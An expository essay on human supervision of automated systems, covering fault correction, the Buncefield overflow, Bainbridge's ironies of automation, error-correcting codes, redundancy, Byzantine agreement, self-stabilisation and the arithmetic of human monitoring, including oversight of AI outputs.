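# Human supervision of highly automated systems and the limits of automatic self-correction

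## Automated systems, faults and the people who watch them

A highly automated system does its task without human action in normal operation. Autopilots, chemical plants, data centres, driverless cars and software agents built on AI models all fit this description to some degree. Many also repair some of their own faults. For example, an operating system restarts a crashed program, or a flight computer stops using a broken sensor. Yet most still have people watching them or on call. The monitoring that remains after a task has become automatic is usually called residual supervision.

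This arrangement raises three questions. Which faults can a system correct by itself? Why do people stay on once the task no longer needs them? And how do time on watch, rotation between duties, handovers and accumulated fatigue change what a human monitor catches? Each kind of evidence on these questions has a weakness. Theoretical results hold only as far as their assumptions do. Controlled experiments can isolate one cause, but they usually use short tasks. Field data describe real work, in which many things change at once. Operating records show where organisations keep people, but less often show why. Incident investigations give the most detail, but they cover cases that went wrong. These kinds of evidence disagree in places, most of all on how fast monitoring performance declines.

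### Five steps from fault to repair

Correcting a fault takes five steps: detect that something is wrong, locate the cause, choose a repair, apply it, and confirm that it worked. This list simplifies one for fault-tolerant computers in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell. In their version, the system detects an error, diagnoses the cause, shuts out the faulty component, switches in a spare or reassigns the work, and finally checks and records the new configuration.

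When a pipeline fills a tank with petrol, a gauge measures the level and a computer closes the inlet valve at a set height. If the gauge sticks, the computer can detect the fault provided it has something to compare the reading with, such as the level predicted from the flow into the tank and the tank's width. Engineers call the gap between the predicted and measured values a residual, and they set an alarm for when it grows too large. The residual alone does not locate the fault, since a stuck gauge, a bad flow meter or a leak could produce one. *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014), where the possible sources of a fault include two flow sensors and a pump, therefore treats detection as only a yes-or-no decision. Separate steps establish the kind of fault, and then its size and how it develops. For a stuck gauge, the computer might then estimate the level from the flow or close the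 valve, after which a second instrument confirms the level.

A person may step in at any of these points. An operator may notice that a reading has stopped changing, walk out to the tank, decide whether to go on filling, turn the valve by hand, or measure the level afterwards with a dipstick. Self-correction in the strict sense means that the system completes all five steps without human help.

Simulations can show an automated system handling a fault from detection to compensation. In one from *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024), a small bias enters one sensor at 50 seconds, a statistical test detects it, and from 125 seconds a reconfigured controller compensates for it. However, the experimenters injected the fault themselves and fixed the time of reconfiguration for the demonstration. According to *Reconfigurable Controller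 Design For Actuator Faults In A Four-Tank System Benchmark* (2012), researchers had worked far more on diagnosing faults than on controllers that compensate for them, and some diagnostic methods may not give such controllers the information they need.

*Buncefield*, a report by the two British agencies that jointly regulate major accident hazards as the Competent Authority, describes how a petrol tank overflowed at a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, on 11 December 2005. At 03:05 the displayed level in Tank 912 stopped changing while petrol kept arriving. The supervisors relied on three alarms, but all three depended on the same gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch higher in the tank should have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was an anti-tamper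 device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapour cloud and told the staff. The cloud exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and at other times they called in a contractor. In terms of the five steps, people had detected the fault, applied a repair and taken a moving needle as confirmation, but they had never properly located the cause.

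### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech often mixes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. At Buncefield, the sticking gauge was a fault, the false level in the computer an error, and the overflow a failure. Many errors never affect the service outside the system, which gives automatic correction a chance to work.

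The words "judged or supposed" matter in that definition because someone has to decide where the search for causes stops. The Competent Authority could have stopped at the gauge and the padlock, but it also traced the causes to poor fault logging, weak oversight of contractors and a site culture that put keeping fuel moving before safety.

The boundary of the system is also a choice. Avižienis and colleagues say that maintenance differs from fault tolerance in needing an outside agent, such as a repairer or test equipment, but that if the boundary is widened to include the repairers, their work counts as fault tolerance in the larger system. A claim that a network "heals itself" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the network is taken to include its on-call engineers.

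Three further terms describe how bad a fault can be.

A **silent fault** triggers no alarm and passes the available checks. The stuck gauge was one, since a constant level is a perfectly plausible reading for a tank at rest. (Computer scientists also use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is usually easier to notice.)

A **common-cause fault** disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The three alarms on Tank 912 all relied on one gauge, so a single fault could disable them all. The switch failed for a separate reason. Redundancy, the use of spare or duplicate parts, helps only against faults that the duplicates do not share.

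A **safe state** is a condition in which a system can stop or wait without causing harm. A petrol tank is in a safe state when its valve is shut, but an aircraft at cruising altitude has no such state. Even where a safe state exists, reaching it may be awkward. At Buncefield, the emergency stop button on the supervisors' screen had never been connected, and staff understood that slowing two of the three pipelines could lead to a financial penalty for the operator.

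### Human roles and how to measure them

A human *in the loop* must approve an action, or supply some input, before the system acts. A human *on the loop* watches the system act and can intervene. A human *on call* does neither until an alarm goes off or a colleague calls, and so arrives without knowing what has been happening. At the tank, these might be a supervisor who authorises each delivery, a supervisor who watches levels rise, and an engineer asleep at home.

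One job often contains several of these roles. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) count monitoring a running AI system, intervening in it and passing the intervention to somebody else as oversight. They adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the person has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in command of themselves (not exhausted, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. In their own workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, so having a person on the loop does not guarantee that the output is checked properly.

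Measuring what a monitor catches requires three numbers. The hit rate is the share of real faults the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a real fault. The table uses invented figures of 100,000 cases, a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Real faults | Faults flagged | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
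|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but when faults are rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and the people who respond to the flags will learn to expect no fault. The same arithmetic applies to automatic detectors, whose designers must trade missed faults against false alarms. In the sensor simulation described above, the experimenters set the alarm threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a detector taking one reading a second on a healthy plant would raise about 864 false alarms a day.

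Hit rates also depend on how tired the monitor is, and tiredness has at least three sources. The first is time on task, the time since the last break or change of work; psychologists call the resulting decline in performance the vigilance decrement. The second is lost sleep combined with the hour of the day, which can affect someone who has just started work. The third is weeks or months of duty, over which tiredness accumulates. A break during a shift helps with the first but does not replace a night's sleep or a period of leave. All three may have been present at Buncefield, where the tank overflowed before dawn. Supervisors worked five 12-hour shifts in a row with no fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought them to 84 hours in seven days. The Competent Authority lists the hours among the pressures on staff but does not name them as the cause, and one accident is hardly enough evidence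 to distinguish the effects of each kind of tiredness.

### Bainbridge's ironies, and a reply

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why the person supervising an automated process has a harder job than the designer expects. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often comes with little support. The operator's job is then to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

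People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that a person can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do so.

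Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant and their sense of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Takeovers also call for more skill than usual, since they happen when something is already wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

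Bainbridge wanted shutdown to be automatic where it is simple and inexpensive. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if none was possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She did not conclude that plants should automate less, but she warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She therefore asked that automatic systems "fail obviously".

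In her paper, she argues from a modest number of studies and does not measure how often these problems occur. Nearly thirty years later, in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed cases from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Because they relied on published cases, they could not determine how widespread the problems were.

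Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) raise a different objection, about how to regard the operator. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they extend Bainbridge's reasoning to the engineers who study people at work. They argue that this profession has treated variation in human performance as a defect and has tried to remove it with training, procedures, better design and automation. But designers work from an imagined version of the job, which always differs from the real one, and people close the gap by varying what they do. In Hollnagel and Dekker's view, removing that variation also removes people's capacity to rescue a failing system. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who, before each heart operation, relabelled channels and rearranged the windows of a new monitoring system so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They also cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an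 airliner with flight-control software that its pilots did not know existed. They argue that by insisting no extra training was necessary, the manufacturer denied pilots the chance to develop the responses they would need.

The cases support a narrower claim than Hollnagel and Dekker's conclusion that no system could function without such variation. Buncefield's eight supervisors adapted too. They freed the stuck gauge by hand, each used the alarm levels in their own way, and they brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock was a sensible extra check. Freeing the gauge kept the tank in service but helped hide how unreliable the gauge had become. Accident reports cannot show whether adaptation saves more systems than it endangers, because they leave out the ordinary shifts on which a workaround prevented an accident.

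## Which faults a system can correct by itself: the theory

To correct a fault without help, a system needs something to compare its present state with, such as spare digits, a second copy of a calculation, or a rule defining which states are allowed. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out exactly what each comparison can achieve, and their guarantees hold as long as faults stay within the stated assumptions. When faults fall outside those assumptions, the mechanism may do nothing or may change a digit that was correct.

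### Error-correcting codes

In the late 1940s, Bell Telephone Laboratories left computers built from thousands of relays, or electrical switches, running unattended on nights and weekends. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, the mathematician Richard Hamming set up a long calculation one Friday in 1947 and returned on Monday to find that an error had stopped it early on. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) reports that two such machines, with 8,900 relays between them, had two or three relay failures a day. Their circuits could already detect these failures, so the machines did not give wrong answers, but the calculations often stopped. Hamming wanted the machines to find the wrong digit and carry on.

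The simplest way to detect an error is a parity check. The sender adds one extra binary digit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If one digit flips on the way, the total becomes odd, which shows the receiver that there is an error but not which digit to change. If two digits flip, the total is even again and the receiver detects no error.

Hamming's code uses several parity checks over overlapping groups of digits, so the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the error. In the seven-digit version, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check digits.

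| Check | Positions covered |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To send the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, the sender puts those four digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The check digits that make each group even are then 0, 1 and 1, and the full word is 0111100. Suppose position 5 flips and 0111000 arrives. The first and third groups now contain a single 1 each, so their checks fail. The second group contains two and passes. The receiver writes 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, starting with the third check, and gets 101, which is binary for 5, so it flips position 5 back.

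Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for an error in each of seven digits and one for no error. Four checks can cover 15 digits, 11 of which carry data, so longer words use a smaller share of their digits for checking. But longer words are also more likely to contain two errors, and the code is designed for at most one.

If two bits are wrong, the correction adds a third error. Suppose positions 5 and 6 both flip and the receiver gets 0111010. The first and second checks fail and the third passes, which gives 011, or 3. The receiver then flips position 3, which was right, and ends up with 0101010, the valid code word for the number 2. Every check now passes, so the correction has turned a detectable error into one that the checks can't detect.

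An eighth digit, which makes the number of 1s in the whole word even, prevents this. A single error makes that number odd, while a double error leaves it even but makes some of the other checks fail. The receiver can therefore detect a double error and stop without attempting a repair. It would still treat three errors as one, because they also make the number of 1s odd.

Hamming described this geometrically, defining the distance between two code words as the number of positions in which they differ. If all the words are at least three apart, a single error leaves the received word closer to the right one than to any other, so the system can correct it. Correcting two errors takes a distance of five. A designer can instead use that distance to correct one error and detect up to three, or to correct none and detect up to four. A code that corrects more errors is therefore less able to recognise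 the errors it cannot correct than a code of the same distance that corrects fewer.

### Copies and votes

An error-correcting code protects data in storage or transit, but it cannot detect a calculation error if the processor encodes the wrong answer correctly. A common remedy is to run the calculation on three machines and take the majority answer. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed this arrangement for space and military computers that nobody could repair while they were running.

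Let r be the probability that one machine works throughout the job. The vote gives the right answer if all three machines work, which has probability r³, or if exactly one fails, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding the two gives

R = 3r² − 2r³.

With r = 0.99, R is about 0.9997. Voting has cut the probability of failure from 0.01 to about 0.0003.

Voting helps only if each machine is right more than half the time. At r = 0.5 the formula gives R = 0.5, so voting changes nothing, and below that it lowers reliability because the majority is usually wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which under their assumptions gives it a 37% chance of finishing. Three complete copies with one vote at the end would have only a 31% chance. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, triplicating each one and voting after every module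 raises the chance to 95%, because each vote can remove a single error before a second one creates a wrong majority.

All of this assumes that the voting circuit never fails and that the machines fail independently of one another. The second assumption matters more. Suppose each machine still fails with probability 0.01, but a tenth of that probability comes from a shared cause, such as a power surge, that disables all the machines together. The shared cause then makes the vote fail with probability 0.001, however many machines there are. Each machine also has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself, and the chance that at least two of three do so is about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent failures. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

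| Copies voting | Probability of failure, all failures independent | Probability of failure, a tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.00100 |

Going from three copies to seven cuts the risk of failure by a factor of about 900 in the middle column, but by less than a fifth in the last column, because the risk there cannot fall below 0.001.

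*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports such a floor in a quantum processor running a repetition code, which spreads one bit of information over many physical parts. Larger codes reduced the error rate until it levelled off at about one in ten billion per cycle. The experimenters traced some of the remaining errors to bursts that struck neighbouring parts together about once an hour. These bursts accounted for every error they saw in one of the largest codes and half of those in somewhat smaller ones.

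A tenth is too high a share for some machinery. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes estimates from failures at American nuclear power plants between 2006 and 2020. For one class of motor-driven pump, the chance that a failure disables two pumps together is about 1.1%. Each such event disables two pumps, so roughly 2% of individual pump failures are shared. Putting 2% into the calculation above gives a failure probability of about 0.0005 for three copies, with a floor of 0.0002.

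The share also varies with the cause. For the same pumps, it was about 3.5% among failures with environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperatures, and about 1.9% among failures caused by human actions. The estimates are getting harder to make because recorded common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

Figures for pumps are of little use for software, because three copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. For a design fault, the shared portion is therefore 100%. Separately written programs should do better, but in an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

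### Agreement when parts send conflicting messages

Majority voting also requires the working processors to start from the same input. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) points out that even a shared wire does not guarantee this, because a faulty sensor can put a borderline voltage on the wire, which one processor reads as 0 and another as 1. The processors therefore have to exchange the values they read, and a faulty processor may send different values to different processors.

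Lamport and his co-authors described this as a problem about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. In a solution, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. The paper shows that with f traitors, a solution requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

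With one traitor, then, three generals are too few. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and sent "attack" to both, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
- The commander is the traitor and sent "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other, and Lieutenant 2 is reporting honestly.

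Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. In the first case he has to attack because a loyal commander ordered it, so he must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, who received "retreat" from the commander, has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, and no procedure can prevent this, because the messages don't contain the information the lieutenants need.

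Four generals can cope with one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, and each then takes the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct values, which outvote the traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three values and make the same choice. The limit for larger numbers is proved by contradiction. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each acting out the parts of two of the six, which is impossible because three generals cannot cope with a traitor.

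The number of messages grows quickly under this method. Tolerating one traitor among four generals takes nine messages, and tolerating two among seven takes 156. The method assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the receiver can tell when one is missing.

Signatures that nobody can forge change the result because they limit the false messages a faulty part can send. A commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare the two orders, so three generals are enough to handle one traitor.

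Neither version guarantees that the agreed value is correct. If a faulty sensor sends the same wrong reading to every processor, they will all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues recommended using several separate sensors for important inputs, which again raises the question of whether the sensors fail independently.

### Recovery from any starting state

Voting and agreement both need most of the parts to be working. A self-stabilising system can recover even when every part is in a wrong state at once, provided that the disturbance then stops. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974), the designer first defines which states of the whole system are legitimate. The system is self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state from any starting state after a finite number of moves, whatever order its parts act in.

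Dijkstra's best-known example is a ring of machines that must take turns, perhaps because they share a printer. The machine whose turn it is holds the "token" (Dijkstra called it a privilege). A state is legitimate when there is exactly one token. The difficulty is that each machine can see only itself and its left neighbour, not the whole ring.

Dijkstra numbered the machines from 0 to N and gave each a counter that runs from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N. There are only two rules:

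- Machine 0 holds a token when its counter equals that of its left-hand neighbour, which is machine N. To move, it adds one to its counter, going back to 0 after K − 1.
- Any other machine holds a token when its counter differs from that of its left-hand neighbour. To move, it copies the neighbour's counter.

Here is one possible recovery with four machines and counters that run from 0 to 3, after some disturbance has scrambled the counters.

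| Event | Counters, machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled start | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 2 copies | 0, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Machine 1 copies | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Machine 2 copies | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds one | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

After three moves only one token is left, and from then on it travels round the ring. Dijkstra left the proof to his readers, but the argument is short. Only machine 0 can introduce a new number, because the others only copy. Those other N machines hold at most N different numbers, and since K is greater than N, they lack at least one. Machine 0 eventually reaches a missing number. It cannot move again until that number has come back to it through machine N, and by then every machine has copied it. All the counters are then equal, so only machine 0 has a token.

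This kind of recovery skips most of the five steps from fault to repair. The machines follow the same rules whether or not a fault has occurred. None of them detects a fault or locates its cause, and none can confirm that the system has recovered. *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, contrasts this approach with Byzantine agreement, which tolerates permanent faults but only if fewer than a third of the parts are faulty. Self-stabilisation can recover even if every part fails, provided the failures are temporary.

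Dijkstra's version also assumes that one machine moves at a time. Later work relaxed assumptions of this kind. *Dijkstra's Self-Stabilizing Algorithm in Unsupportive Environments* (Dolev and Herman, 2001) gives versions that work with weaker forms of communication between neighbours.

The condition that the program must survive is harder to relax. The guarantee holds if a disturbance scrambles the counters, but not if it changes the two rules, for example by making one machine copy the wrong neighbour. Dolev and Yagel (2008), in *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems*, addressed this by automatically reinstalling and restarting the operating system at intervals. Another of their designs reinstalls only the executable code and checks the stored data against a set of conditions. Something still has to trigger the reinstallation. A patent by Dolev and Haviv (2011), *Apparatus and methods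 for stabilization of processors, operating systems*, assigns part of this job to a watchdog, a separate piece of hardware that sets the processor to a known state. The watchdog must be self-stabilising, and the copy used for reinstallation must be sound. Each layer protects the one above it, but the lowest layer has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can correct its faults.

### Where self-correction stops, and whether a person could do better

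Six limits follow from these mechanisms. They also apply to a human supervisor who has only the information in the machine. A person can do better by bringing something the system lacks, such as a fact, a new observation or another way to reach the failed part.

The first limit is a wrong specification. Each mechanism restores or preserves whatever its designers declared to be correct. If a program produces 13 where its users needed 12, Hamming's code will preserve the 13, and three copies of the program will all produce it, so a vote among them won't reveal the error. To catch it, a person has to know what the system is for and be able to compare its results with that purpose. Hamming mentioned telephone customers, who notice persistent faults that the exchange's own checks miss. They can do this without understanding relays because they know whom they meant to call. An engineer who tests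 the output only against the written specification will miss the same error that the machine misses.

With a common-cause fault, the copies agree, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. At Buncefield, a person with a dipstick could have found the true level, but a second supervisor looking at the same screen would not have helped. To think of using a dipstick, the person needs to know which readings depend on which instruments, and that displays that look healthy may all come from a single source. People can also be the shared cause, for example when a technician makes the same maintenance error on every pump.

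Damage to the checker is dangerous because the rest of the system relies on its output. Adding a single voting circuit that works with probability 0.999 to three machines with r = 0.99 raises the probability of failure from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, so the voter causes most of the failures. Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well, which helps up to a point. If their computer must run for its average time to failure, its reliability peaks at 98.8% when it is divided into about 1,000 modules. Dividing it further makes it less reliable because every extra module adds voting circuits that can fail.

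A person can test a checker by giving it a known fault and seeing whether it responds. The person needs to know the correct response and how to put the checker back into service afterwards. Someone who understood the padlock on Buncefield's high-level switch could have discovered, before the tank overflowed, that the switch was not ready to work.

Sometimes two faults have the same symptoms. The word 0111010 may be a 2 with one wrong digit or a 12 with two, and it is impossible to tell which from the word alone. Hamming's code assumes a single error and corrects the word to 2. If each digit flips independently with probability 0.01, and the sender is as likely to send 2 as 12, then 2 is 99 times as likely as 12. But the two errors that turn a 12 into this word are next to each other, so if interference on the line tends to flip neighbouring digits together, 12 may be more likely.

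A person who knows about the interference can judge the message better than the decoder can, although a designer who knew about it could have built the same knowledge into the decoder. Without that knowledge, the person must get more evidence, for instance by asking the sender to repeat the message or, when a tank's level does not match the flow, by walking out to look for a leak. The person needs to know which causes are possible and which observation would tell them apart. Only seeing the same ambiguous display many times doesn't teach this.

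A repair may also need the part that has failed. A computer cannot download a fresh copy of its network software if that software has broken, and a program that restarts other programs cannot do so after it has crashed. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, the software that maintained a vital address record could no longer correct it. People can often do better because they can reach the equipment by another route, such as a separate network, a manual valve or a spare power supply, but not if their only access runs through the broken part. They also need to know that the route exists, have permission to use it, and understand the order in which to restore things.

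Finally, some harm cannot be undone. Resetting a computer's memory to an earlier state does not bring back petrol that has run out of a tank. Voting removes a wrong answer before anything acts on it, provided that enough copies are right. A self-stabilising ring gives no such protection while it recovers, because two machines may both hold a token and use the shared equipment at the same time. Dijkstra's guarantee is only that the ring will recover after a finite number of moves.

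One way a system can prevent irreversible harm is to wait in a safe state, as a spacecraft does when it suspends its work until it receives instructions from the ground. A person can also prevent such harm by holding back an action or stopping it early, but afterwards can only limit the damage. To do this, the person must know which actions are irreversible, recognise that one is about to happen, and have enough time to prevent it. There may not be enough time if a fault develops within seconds.

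## How much protection a human monitor adds: the arithmetic

Suppose a machine acts without waiting for approval, and one action in 10,000 is still faulty after its own checks. A person watches the actions and misses 20% of the faults. If the person's misses are independent of the machine's, one action in 50,000 is faulty and missed by both (1/10,000 × 0.2 = 1/50,000), so the monitor reduces undetected faults by a factor of five.

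A monitor adds much less protection if the faults that survive the machine's checks are the ones that look right. If the monitor misses 80% of those, one action in 12,500 is faulty and gets through, only 1.25 times better than with no monitor.

The same person can miss 20% of faults without an automatic check and 80% with one. If 800 of 1,000 faults are conspicuous and 200 are plausible, a monitor who misses 5% of the conspicuous ones (40) and 80% of the plausible ones (160) misses 200 in total, or 20%. If an automatic check then removes every conspicuous fault, only the 200 plausible ones reach the monitor. That is an improvement, but the monitor still misses 80% of them. A hit rate measured on the full range of faults will therefore overstate the share a person catches after a good automatic check.

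A second monitor who also misses 20% would bring one in 50,000 down to one in 250,000, but only if the two people's misses are independent.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that detecting errors protects people only to the extent that the available interventions work. If the monitor flags 80% of faults and 90% of interventions succeed, together they stop 72% of faults, and about one action in 36,000 does harm.

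### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A monitor can catch more faults by distinguishing them better from harmless cases or by flagging cases on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the simplest version, in which each case gives the monitor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the amounts for the two groups follow overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the monitor flags a case.

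*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that review recommendations, shows why one accuracy score cannot replace these two numbers. A long explanation that looks careful might make it harder for the reviewer to tell flawed work from sound work, which would lower sensitivity. It might instead make the reviewer more suspicious of everything, so that it rejects more sound work even though its sensitivity is unchanged. A designer would need a different remedy for each problem.

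A monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 3.2. In a million actions, 100 are faulty, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones, so only one flag in 126 marks a real fault. False alarms can also do harm if a flag interrupts a process that was working. If one in 125 of these needless interruptions does as much harm as a fault, the monitor has no net benefit.

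The monitor could flag less often, but would then miss more faults. Douer and Meyer give a formula for the best compromise:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

Here p is the prevalence of faults, and each cost is the difference in value between the right response and the wrong one. The monitor should flag a fault only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a fault as under normal operation. When faults are rare, (1 − p)/p is large, so the monitor should require strong evidence unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

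The table applies this to a million actions with 100 faults. Sensitivity is the same in every row.

| Hit rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that makes this setting best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | about 64,000 | 0.15% | about 12,000 |
| 80% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% | about 950 |
| 50% | 50 | about 770 | 6% | about 66 |
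| 9% | 9 | 3 or 4 | about 70% | 1 |

If a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, the best policy is to let 91% of the faults through. An 80% hit rate makes sense only if a miss does about 950 times as much harm. That ratio is plausible for a fault that could bring down an aircraft, but the monitor may face different consequences from the organisation. False alarms happen many times a day, and each one takes up a colleague's time and reduces the monitor's credibility. A missed fault may be discovered much later or never. A monitor who responds to those incentives will move down the table without becoming any worse at seeing faults. Laboratory experiments have tested separately whether rarity itself makes people miss more.

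An automatic alarm also changes the monitor's criterion for flagging an action. Suppose the alarm sounds for 90% of faults and 5% of harmless actions. The chance of a fault is then about one in 560 after an alarm and about one in 95,000 after silence. According to Douer and Meyer's formula, the monitor should therefore flag more readily after an alarm and less readily after silence. For a monitor who starts in the 80% row, and for whom one miss is still as bad as 950 false alarms, the hit rate rises to 96% on faults that set off the alarm and falls to 55% on faults that do not.

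This is a sensible policy. The person now catches 92% of all faults instead of 80%, and raises about half as many false alarms. But the person is now worse at catching the faults that the alarm misses. The person's misses can therefore depend on the alarm's even when the two use independent evidence, as this calculation assumes.

Overall performance can hide a shift in people's decision thresholds, so two teams with equal accuracy may be making different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help a person test hypotheses, and reports that the second kind leaves people's thresholds close to where they are without AI.

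Douer and Meyer also measure how much a person's decisions add to the machine's, using the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. This share is 0 if the person always does what the machine indicates and 1 if the two are unrelated. In two laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. The measure captures independence, which is only part of protection, since a monitor who tossed a coin for every case would score 1.

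### How many systems one person can supervise

These calculations assume that the monitor has time to look at everything. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple limit called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. If NT is the time a robot works acceptably without attention, and IT is the time each intervention takes, then

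fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT.

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run 10 such robots, a fan-out of 10. This number is easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich note that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer, though the work also takes longer.

Interventions take longer as robots are added, although the formula treats their length as fixed. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, split an intervention into four parts: choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. In their experiments, students raced to search simulated mazes with 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.5 robots busy when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles,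 they kept 9.1 of the planning robots busy. The races had cash prizes because some earlier volunteers had collected their money without really trying, so these results are for motivated people over short periods.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help. If WT is that time, the formula becomes

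fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

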